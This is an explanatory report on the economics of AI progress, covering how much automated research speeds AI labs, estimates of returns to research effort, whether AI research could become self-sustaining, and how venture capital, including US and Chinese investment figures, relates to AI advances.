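Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

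This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because DeepMind measured progress and OpenAI mostly measured how much its researchers used agents. Usage can double every month while progress hardly changes if agents speed up only part of the work. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of a research project's time, and agents make it ten times faster. The project now takes 64% as long as before, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to about 1.7 times. The remaining time is spent choosing what to study, waiting for experiments to finish and working out what the results mean.

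OpenAI expects the same thing to happen in its own research. It warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also warns that compute may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. Agents also use compute that could have gone to experiments.

DeepMind's position may have changed since October. In an interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making automated research the core of its business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

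Headcount was already an imperfect measure of research effort, and since the spring of 2026 it has probably understated how fast effort is growing at OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab can now add a lot of research labour without hiring anyone, and Neely points out that it can cut that labour back in an afternoon. Outsiders would need to know how many employees do research, and how much of the research budget goes to experiments and to agents, to estimate total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the labs to publish these figures.

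## How much progress does a doubling of research effort bring?

Each doubling of research effort in AI has probably produced roughly one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which halves the compute needed for a model of the same quality. The true figure could be less than half a doubling or more than two and a half doublings, because outsiders can't measure efficiency or research effort well. If the figure is above one, AI systems that did all their own research could in principle keep speeding up progress without extra people or chips.

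### Why steady progress takes more researchers

Chip makers kept Moore's law going by hiring more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling chip density every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at about the same percentage rate, so the average researcher contributed less than an eighteenth as much to that growth as before.

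The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while density doubled about twenty times in roughly four decades. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with about five doublings of density. A field can keep advancing quickly while ideas get much harder to find, as long as its research effort grows fast enough.

### The idea production function

Economists describe this pattern with an idea production function, which relates the pace of discovery to current research effort and to what people have already discovered. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies a standard version to AI:

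dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI it can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which is how Cunningham and colleagues use it.
- dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per year.
- R is research effort.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) is at most 1, and lower values mean more duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast, because many of them try the same ideas.
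- β (beta) is above 0 if ideas get harder to find, and higher values mean that they get harder more quickly.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If research effort stays constant, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29% when β = 0.5 and by half when β = 1.

AI researchers have already used up some easy ideas. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and finding a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. Researchers can make each of these gains only once, so the next improvement takes more work.

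The equation also gives a way to measure how much research achieves. Taking logarithms gives

ln g_A = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

Over time, the right-hand side changes at the rate λ × g_R − β × g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort in log points. If technology grows steadily, g_A is constant, so this rate of change must be zero. Then λ × g_R = β × g_A, and

returns to research = λ / β = g_A / g_R

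The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The growth rates of efficiency and effort are enough to estimate them. But if growth is steady, the data can't separate the effect of duplicated work (λ) from that of ideas getting harder to find (β). A field with little duplication where ideas quickly get harder to find can have the same returns as one with a lot of duplication where they do so slowly.

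### The calculation for AI

For the growth of efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates from earlier studies:

| What the study measured | Period | Growth per year | Log points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1/6 |
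| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Compute needed to train image-recognition models to a fixed performance | about a decade from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, so efficiency doubles about every nine months. The estimate for running models gets the most weight because the compute needed to run them determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support. But that estimate covers only a few open models over about a year and a half, with compute inferred from prices. Its 90% interval is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year.

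For the growth of effort, Tadepalli uses the number of staff at frontier labs since late 2022. One source gives 0.85 log points a year for OpenAI, and another gives about 0.88 for AI labs more generally. The baseline is 0.86, which means that staff numbers grow 2.4-fold a year. The returns to research are therefore

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

So a doubling of effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. In 95% of cases the returns were between 0.45 and 2.52, which means that a doubling of effort makes AI between 1.37 and almost six times as efficient.

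The estimate of efficiency growth has some independent support. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on its basic training task fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 0.94 log points a year. Hernandez and Brown report a much slower gain for image recognition, 44-fold in seven years. That is 0.54 log points a year, compared with the 0.92 in the table. Studies can differ this much even on the same kind of task, depending on the performance level they choose and the models they compare.

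### What counts as effort

The returns depend just as much on the growth of research effort. The next table keeps efficiency growth at 0.92 and changes only the measure of effort.

| Measure of research effort | Growth in log points per year | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Doubling every two years | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI staff, from public reports | 0.53 | 1.7 |
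| Tadepalli's baseline | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Anthropic staff, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Lab staff and experimental compute combined | 1.15 | 0.80 |

If research effort had doubled only every two years, the same progress would have come from much slower growth in effort. Each doubling would then have brought 2.6 doublings of efficiency, more than twice the baseline estimate and just above the top of Tadepalli's 95% range.

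The choice between measuring the labs and measuring the whole field depends partly on where useful ideas come from. The frontier labs' own staff growth is the right measure if they make most of the relevant discoveries, but the whole field should count if they mostly build on ideas that others publish. The number of AI papers has grown by only 0.084 log points a year, and using that figure would put the returns at about 11. That is probably far too high, because most AI papers aren't about making large models more efficient and the labs no longer publish much of what they find.

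Even the figures for a single lab are unclear. Tadepalli describes OpenAI's staff as growing about 2.3-fold a year in one part of the paper and "almost doubling" each year in another. At the slower rate, the returns would be at least 1.3.

Total staff is also an imperfect measure of research effort. The labs' research staff have probably grown more slowly than their total staff, so using total staff makes the returns look too low. But counting people leaves out experimental compute, which has grown faster, and that makes the returns look too high. These errors partly cancel, but outsiders can't tell by how much. AI agents have also added research labour, but too little before 2026 to change these historical estimates much.

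The two growth rates also come from different periods. Staff growth covers the years since late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates mostly describe the decade before. Between 2016 and early 2023, OpenAI's staff doubled only every two to two and a half years. Combining that slower growth with the efficiency growth of 0.99 log points a year for language models from 2012 to 2023 gives returns of 2.9 to 3.6. This comparison is also flawed, because OpenAI was one small lab among many and most of the efficiency gains came from elsewhere.

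The sudden increase in hiring also breaks the assumption of steady growth. When effort starts to grow faster, efficiency growth rises only gradually towards its new rate. If λ and β are both 1 and effort growth jumps from 0.35 to 0.86 log points a year, efficiency growth would take about four years to come close to its new rate. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth before then underestimates the returns.

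### Chess, images and language

Earlier studies applied the same idea to particular kinds of AI. Tadepalli collects the results:

| Kind of AI | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho made the chess estimate. Davidson and Houlden made the first vision estimate, and Ho and Whitfill made the second vision estimate and the language model estimate. Eth and Davidson compared several fields and gave only a range of 1 to 4.

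Research effort appears to have had more than twice the returns in language models as in computer chess. This is plausible because people had worked on computer chess for decades before large language models existed and may have used up more of the easy ideas. But the difference could be due to chance. A value of 1.1 falls within every range in the table, so the returns could be the same in all three fields.

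The rough agreement among these estimates isn't strong evidence that the true value is close to one, because a small group of researchers produced most of them with similar methods. If their measures of effort share a bias, averaging the results won't remove it.

The figure of about five for chips is not directly comparable, because it is based on density rather than the compute needed for a given task. Estimated returns depend on the unit used to measure progress. If researchers had measured the width of a chip's circuits instead of how many fit in a given area, the same history would show half as many doublings and therefore half the returns.

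### Could AI research sustain itself?

Efficiency is a useful measure of AI progress because it affects how much research AI can do. Suppose AI systems did all AI research on a fixed number of chips. If they doubled their own efficiency, twice as many could run on those chips, so research effort would double. With returns above one, that would more than double efficiency again, and progress would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration because it needs no additional people or compute. With returns below one, progress would slow down.

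Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is just above this threshold, and people still do part of the research. In the simple idea production function, all research labour is interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

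In Tadepalli's own model, AI must therefore both become more efficient at the tasks it can do and take over new tasks quickly enough. If it takes over new tasks too slowly, the tasks that only people can do become a bottleneck, however efficiently AI does the rest. If it takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work, which also slows progress.

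To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. The returns for capability are

k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R) = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and s is the share of that growth that came from better software rather than more compute, about 46%. The number k depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Its value of 1.31 means that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that only people could do before. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is 0.61, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another.

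The estimate for capability is therefore well above the threshold, but its 95% range is 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate of k is especially weak, because it depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task that took more than one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the returns for capability to about 1.4. No direct estimate of σ exists for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value from Epoch AI's economic model.

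Both conditions held in 49% of the simulated cases. In 37%, only the capability condition held. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the input ranges only reflect the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing which uncertain input matters most. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than learning all the other inputs together. The model leaves out experimental compute. If AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments, progress could slow even with both conditions met.

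Cunningham and colleagues use another method and conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback appears to be getting stronger. Their condition has three parts:

returns to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from efficiency > 1

One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests on a single scale. It assumes that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so returns are exactly 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency (one log point) adds about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, each additional point would therefore have to raise research effort by 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model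 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16 = 0.087 log points, or about 9%, for each point. This assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in early 2025, which is a guess.

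That conclusion depends on returns of 1. If returns are 1.89, as estimated for language models, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, and the 9% would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely too high, and total research effort rises by less than the speedup in staff's tasks because research also needs compute. If AI had only doubled research effort, the gain would be about 4% per point, and returns would have to exceed 3.5.

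An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase in the effect of each point. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The effect of the next point could therefore be larger than 9%, even if the average effect was smaller.

An acceleration could also be brief. AI may be best at improving things that are easy to test, such as the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already reaches 50% of the chips' maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. After that, progress would depend on parts of AI research in which AI helps less.

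### How much of the progress is due to compute

Some of the efficiency gains that these studies credit to research would have been much smaller without larger computers. The third estimate in Tadepalli's average comes from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of models with and without certain innovations. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute multiplied efficiency by about 2,700, and all other changes multiplied it by about 2.6.

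This makes it hard to say what research alone achieved. An innovation might save little compute in a small model and a lot in a large one. Researchers had to discover it, but the large saving appeared only because labs built much larger models. If efficiency growth were just the 0.09 log points that don't depend on scale, Tadepalli's calculation would give returns of about 0.1 instead of 1.07. The lower figure is too pessimistic for labs that already have enormous computers, since they can use ideas that work only at that scale. But it suggests that returns measured while compute was growing rapidly may not hold if compute stops growing.

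Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency growth that cover more of a model's development, including 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. If research effort triples each year, these imply returns of 1.1 and 2.1. They also cite an argument that most improvements in algorithms are really improvements in training data. If so, labs' spending on data is also a research input, and there is hardly any public information about it.

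### Using payrolls instead

Douglas and Verstyuk avoid some of these problems by using payrolls, rather than AI data, to set the weights in their formula. The formula is Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is computing power, L is people and A is overall productivity (not algorithmic efficiency here). The weights come from the payrolls of American research organisations in 2017. This method assumes that managers choose the best mix of computers and staff and pay competitive prices for both. Using payrolls from the whole economy would lower the weight for people from 0.8 to about 0.55.

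According to this formula, doubling the staff while keeping the same computers raises output by 74%, compared with 15% for doubling the computing power alone.

The formula's main success is matching the ten-year doubling time of AI papers and patents. Douglas and Verstyuk did not adjust the weights to get this match. For each measure of output they fitted only a constant, which moves the predicted line up or down without changing its slope.

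The resulting lines account for 93% of the variation in patents and 88% of the variation in papers over about five decades. The fit is looser for chess ratings (79%), the study's own index of AI test results (73%), language modelling (71%) and image recognition (66%). These percentages are less impressive than they look, because two series that both rise for decades will usually fit each other well. Language modelling also has only nine observations, and image recognition only twelve.

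The formula mostly underestimates the number of papers and patents in earlier decades and usually overestimates it in the last decade. The pattern is reversed for chess and other tests of performance, which have recently improved faster than predicted.

One likely reason is that the data understate how much computing power AI now uses, because Douglas and Verstyuk hold AI's share of all computers constant. They start with what American businesses spend on computers of all kinds, divide it by the price of computing power and subtract old machines as they wear out. But Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had revenue equal to 1% of this spending in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. These figures aren't AI's exact share, since Nvidia also sells chips for games and to customers outside the United States, but they make a constant share very hard to believe.

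A faster rise in AI compute would remove much of the discrepancy. If all AI compute had doubled every six months, as the compute used to train leading models did between 2010 and 2022, a weight of 0.2 on compute would make output double every two and a half years even without more staff, which is about how fast the index of test results grew. The number of papers would then fit worse, because it grew much more slowly.

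The payroll weights may not suit frontier labs. They come from an industry that spends most of its money on people, whereas staff probably account for no more than a quarter of Anthropic's research costs. Weights based on those costs would be about 0.75 for compute and 0.25 for people. Doubling the staff would then raise output by 19% instead of 74%, and doubling compute would raise it by 68% instead of 15%.

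It is hard to tell from historical data which weights are right, because staff and compute have risen together. The estimates of returns therefore apply best to a lab that doubles both, and are a much weaker guide to one that doubles its researchers but can't get more chips.

The two approaches also treat past discoveries differently. In the idea production function, today's progress builds on earlier ideas and uses up the easiest ones. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula leaves out past discoveries, so the same people and computers produce the same output every year. This assumption is reasonable for papers, since researchers can keep writing them at a steady rate, but it works less well for test scores. If the number of researchers and computers fell, the formula would predict worse AI, even though researchers would still know how to build the existing models. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge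 this problem and note that they would have to assume that productivity had risen to make up the difference.

### What AI researchers think

AI researchers think that every major input has mattered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question asked them to estimate how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if only half as much of an input had been available.

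Respondents expected a smaller fall in the price of computing to reduce AI progress the most. They expected halving researcher effort or halving progress in algorithms to reduce it the least, and they placed funding and work on training data in between. Grace and colleagues show the size of each effect only in a chart. They describe the answers as fairly evenly spread across the inputs, and take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress.

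The ranking doesn't show that computing matters more than researcher effort, because the question about computing described a larger change than the others. Respondents had to imagine that computing prices had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price fell 32-fold in a decade, it would have fallen only 5.7-fold in this scenario, leaving computing 5.7 times as expensive as it really was. For researcher effort, respondents had to imagine only a halving.

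The question about researcher effort is ambiguous too. If effort doubles every two years, halving it in every year puts it two years behind. Under the idea production function, that delay would reduce a decade's progress by roughly a fifth. If effort grows as fast as Tadepalli assumes, the delay is only about ten months, or 8% of the decade. Under Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, output would instead fall by 43%. Respondents who understood the question could therefore give very different answers.

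Some respondents probably misunderstood the question. For every input, Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0% (no difference) and 100% (no progress at all) than they expected. Both answers are hard to believe for an input as basic as researcher effort. Respondents may have given the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost, which would reverse the meaning of 0% and 100%. About 15% of the people invited took part in the survey, so they may not have been typical.

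The survey also casts some doubt on the assumption of steady growth. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 60% of respondents in 2023 said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17% said the first half. These impressions don't measure efficiency, but they are consistent with efficiency improving faster as investment and hiring grew.

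A newer survey would help, because researchers in 2023 had little experience of AI agents that could do part of their work. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). Those results don't appear to have been published yet.

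## Does venture capital cause AI progress or follow it?

Venture capital both causes AI progress and follows it. Investors have put far more money into AI after visible breakthroughs, and in recent years that money has paid for models that OpenAI and Anthropic could not otherwise have trained. Nobody has measured how much later AI would have reached its present level without venture capital. Studies of earlier industries suggest that extra venture capital leads to more patents, but the sums were much smaller. China's best models are close to America's despite far less private investment, though this is weaker evidence against venture capital's importance than it seems.

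### Why a correlation proves little

Investors prefer fields that are already advancing, so money and progress would rise together even if the money had no effect. Two equations show the problem:

progress = θ × money + u

money = φ × progress + v

Here θ (theta) is the effect of money on progress, and φ (phi) is how strongly investors respond to progress. The term u stands for everything else that causes progress, such as a good idea at a university, and v for everything else that brings in money, such as low interest rates.

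Someone who plots past progress against past money and fits a straight line gets the slope

(θ × var(v) + φ × var(u)) / (var(v) + φ² × var(u))

where var measures how much a term varies. Suppose that money has no effect at all (θ = 0), that φ is 1, and that u and v vary equally. The slope is then 0.5, so each unit of money appears to bring half a unit of progress when it really brings none.

To find θ, a researcher needs an event that changed v but not u. If investors suddenly have more to invest for reasons unrelated to technology, any extra progress that follows must come from the money. θ is then the change in progress divided by the change in money.

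### Pension money after 1979

The best-known study of this kind, Kortum and Lerner's *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (2000), uses a change in American pension rules to study patents in twenty US industries over three decades. Many pension funds had avoided venture capital because the law required them to invest prudently. In 1979 the US Department of Labor clarified that this did not rule out risky investments, and venture funds were soon raising much more money.

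"Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation", by Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner, found that industries patented significantly more when venture capital increased. From 1983 to 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3% of corporate R&D spending but may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations. SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes regional innovation, quotes a July 2000 version of the paper, which estimates that a dollar of venture capital was about three times as effective at stimulating patenting as a dollar of corporate R&D.

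These figures fit together. If a venture dollar produces b times as many patents as an R&D dollar, and v is now the ratio of venture capital to R&D, then venture capital's share of patents is

b × v / (1 + b × v)

With b = 3 and v = 0.03, the share is 8.3%.

Putting today's AI figures into this formula would be a mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Private investment in American AI companies was about two thirds of that, though the comparison is loose because infrastructure is not the same as R&D. With a ratio of two thirds, the formula would attribute two thirds of all innovation to venture capital. But Kortum and Lerner studied a period when venture capital was scarce and investors could choose a few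 very promising companies. The last billion dollars in a $65 billion round probably achieves much less than the first.

The equations also rely on separating the effect of the pension change from other causes of patenting, which is difficult. The early 1980s brought the personal computer and stronger legal protection for patents, and both could have raised patenting in the industries that venture capitalists liked. Startups may also patent more than large companies do for the same amount of invention, because a patent helps impress investors and keep competitors away.

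Ueda and Hirukawa extended the analysis to the late 1990s and found an even stronger effect on patents. But they found no effect on the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that labour, machines and materials don't explain. So either the extra inventions were not very useful, or their benefits went elsewhere, for instance to customers in other industries.

More recent work shows that the pension change did at least create companies. Li (2025) followed more than 450,000 American scientists and compared those in specialties involving intangible work with those in tangible ones, because founders with few physical assets have little to offer a bank as security and so depend more on venture capital. After the change, scientists in intangible specialties started 6% more businesses than the others, mostly in counties where venture capitalists were present. The difference was as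 high as 26% among scientists who already held patents, worked in business or earned high wages.

AI research resembles the intangible specialties, since a new lab's main assets are its people and ideas. Li's evidence therefore makes it plausible that venture capital has allowed AI researchers to found labs they could not have started with a bank loan. It doesn't show whether those researchers achieved more than they would have at their old employers.

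### Direct flights to startups

Venture capitalists also advise companies, sit on their boards and help them hire. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend used the opening of new airline routes as a natural experiment to test whether this involvement matters. A direct flight makes it easier for investors to visit a company they already partly own, but it has nothing to do with why they chose that company.

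The sample covers 22,986 American companies and their 3,158 lead investors between 1977 and 2006. In 1,131 cases, a new route cut the round trip between investor and company by an average of 126 minutes. Bernstein and colleagues compared how these companies' results changed after the new route with how results changed over the same years at companies whose investors gained no faster journey.

After a new route opened, companies produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. They were also slightly more likely to go public or sell themselves for a substantial sum. These effects are small, but the new route saved investors only about two hours per visit.

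A booming city might attract both new flights and new inventions, which would produce the same pattern. Bernstein and colleagues therefore controlled for everything that happened in the investor's or the company's city each year. The result also held for routes that opened only because two airlines merged or an airline set up a new hub. The effect came mainly from lead investors, who usually supervise a company more closely than other investors do. Of 306 venture capitalists who answered a survey, almost 90% agreed that they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight.

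This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the pension study, but it answers a narrower question. All the companies already had funding, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Advice from an experienced investor could matter a good deal to a two-person AI startup. It probably matters much less to Anthropic or OpenAI than the tens of billions of dollars that come with it, because few investors know more about training large models than the labs' staff.

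The effects may also take time. Gill et al. (2024) studied companies that had patented before they received venture capital. Patenting sped up in those with highly involved investors, two to three years after the first investment.

### Which came first in other industries

In *Venture Capital and Innovation* (2011), Hirukawa and Ueda took another approach. They asked whether past venture investment in American manufacturing industries helped to predict later innovation, or whether past innovation helped to predict later investment. Their data run to 2001 and so include the venture boom of the late 1990s.

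Investment more often followed innovation than led it. After productivity grew faster in an industry, investors tended to put more money into first funding rounds there. The evidence that investment led to innovation was weak. First-round investment was associated with faster productivity growth two years later, but venture investment was associated with slower productivity growth and fewer patents after one year.

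Hirukawa and Ueda suggest several reasons for the negative link. Companies with plenty of money may make poor decisions or persist with failing projects. Investors may push a company to stop inventing and start selling. Or a boom may end in a slump, with investment peaking just before productivity slows.

The results depend on how one measures innovation. Hirukawa and Ueda found no sign that patents led to venture capital in American manufacturing. Geronikolaou and Papachristou (2007) found that patents did lead to venture capital in Europe, and concluded that patents should count as an input to venture investment.

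Tests based on timing can mislead when applied to AI, because investors try to predict breakthroughs. If they correctly expect one, their money arrives first even if it contributes nothing. The timing studies and the pension study are compatible, because most changes in venture investment could be responses to new technology while an extra dollar still produces some extra invention.

### AlexNet and ChatGPT

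The deep learning boom began without venture capital. Three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet in 2012 on two graphics cards made for video games. By then, Google had a team working on large neural networks, which it funded from its own profits.

CB Insights counted fewer than ten funding deals for deep learning startups in 2013, but more than 70 in the roughly two years from January 2015. Most of this investment therefore came after AlexNet, the 2012 breakthrough.

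The timing is less clear for AI as a whole. Deals for AI startups rose from roughly 70 in 2011 to nearly 400 in 2015, according to CB Insights (2016). Without the figures for the years in between, we can't tell how much of that growth came before AlexNet. One of the largest rounds of 2015 went to Avant, a personal-loan company that uses machine learning but whose business had little to do with image recognition. Corporate AI investment doubled about every 2.1 years from 2013 to 2017, hardly faster than its average since. The surge in deep learning after AlexNet was too small to stand out in the total.

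The response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was much larger. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) puts funding for generative AI in 2023 at $25.2 billion, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. (Its accompanying article gives the increase as nearly ninefold.) Total private AI investment fell that year, and subtracting generative AI suggests that funding for other AI companies dropped by more than a quarter.

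That contrast makes it unlikely that cheap money caused the rise. If investors had just had more to spend, they would probably have spent more on other kinds of AI too, but they moved their money towards the kind that had just impressed them.

The 2023 surge in investment followed ChatGPT, but ChatGPT itself depended on earlier investment. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, when the company had no comparable product to sell.

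### Models that needed outside money

OpenAI's language models also depended on research that no venture investor had funded. In 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models. Google published the idea, so startups could use it without paying for the research.

Discovering the transformer cost little compared with training later models. RTInsights' *Stanford’s 2024 AI Index Report Highlights Key Trends* reports that the original model cost under $1,000 to train, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini cost over $100 million each. This comparison exaggerates the rise, because some estimates for GPT-4 are lower and the first transformer was a small translation model. Even so, the cost of training a leading model grew by several orders of magnitude within about six years.

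At that price, public research funding can't pay for frontier models. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US National Science Foundation announced between $100 million and $140 million for its National AI Research Institutes in both 2020 and 2023. The whole sum, which was split among several institutes, would have paid for about one training run. Before 2016, universities produced at least as many notable AI models as companies did. In 2023, companies produced 51 and universities 15, and the two produced another 21 together, according to RTInsights.

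Google could pay for its models with advertising revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no established business, so they needed outside capital to train comparable ones. In 2025, OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle, according to Stanford HAI. That averages $60 billion a year from 2027. A bank would have been very unlikely to lend a young company that much based on its plans.

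Outside money was a cause of progress at these two labs, because their models would not exist without it. This doesn't establish how much the money advanced the whole field. If OpenAI had failed to raise money, its researchers might have stayed at Google or joined other large companies, which could have trained similar models a little later. Google had the transformer, its own chips and plenty of cash.

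But Google also had less reason to hurry. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts is riskier for a company with a profitable search engine than for a startup with little to lose. After ChatGPT, Google and its competitors moved much faster. If competition from startups brought forward spending inside large companies, the effect of venture capital was larger than the startups' own research suggests. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so any estimate of the delay is a judgement. (Even Google's lab owes something to venture capital, since DeepMind began as a startup in 2010 and Google bought it four years later.)

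### China's smaller investment

If venture capital were the main cause of AI progress, the country with far more of it should be far ahead. The United States has attracted much more private AI investment than China, and the gap has grown quickly. The table uses figures from the AI Index. Those for 2024 come from its 2025 edition, as reported by JPT, an oil industry magazine.

| Period | United States, $ billion | China, $ billion | Ratio |
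|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67.2 | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| 2024 | 109.1 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23.1 |
| 2013–2025, total | 757.3 | 131.8 | 5.7 |

America's lead in performance seems to have shrunk over the same years. According to *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026.

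The 2.7% figure means less than it appears to. It comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview at 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

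Only the difference between two such ratings has a meaning, because the zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the gap would shrink to 1.6% although neither model had changed. The usual formula for converting ratings into results is more informative:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would prefer Claude in about 56% of comparisons, ignoring ties. That is a small lead, but these votes reflect what people like in a chat, and two models can please users almost equally even when one is much better at long, difficult work. The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2023 gaps are in test scores, so comparing them with the 2.7% can't show how much of the gap has closed.

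The investment ratio is misleading too. A model released in early 2026 depends on years of earlier research, so a single year's funding is a poor measure of the investment behind it. Total investment since 2013 is a better measure, and by that measure the American lead is less than sixfold. The American figure for 2025 also includes money that companies had not yet spent.

### Chinese money that the ratio leaves out

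China's government invests through guidance funds, state-run funds that seek profits while supporting industrial policy. The AI Index's private investment figures omit them. Beraja and colleagues traced this money through up to four layers of funds and found that $184 billion had reached 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Adding all of it to China's private total since 2013 would cut America's lead from 5.7 times to about 2.4 times.

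That adjustment is probably too generous to China. Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by searching official business descriptions for keywords including "big data", "robotics" and "automation". The search found about 1.4 million firms, most of which probably have little to do with frontier research. But their data stop in 2023, and Stanford HAI notes that China announced a further $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies in March 2025.

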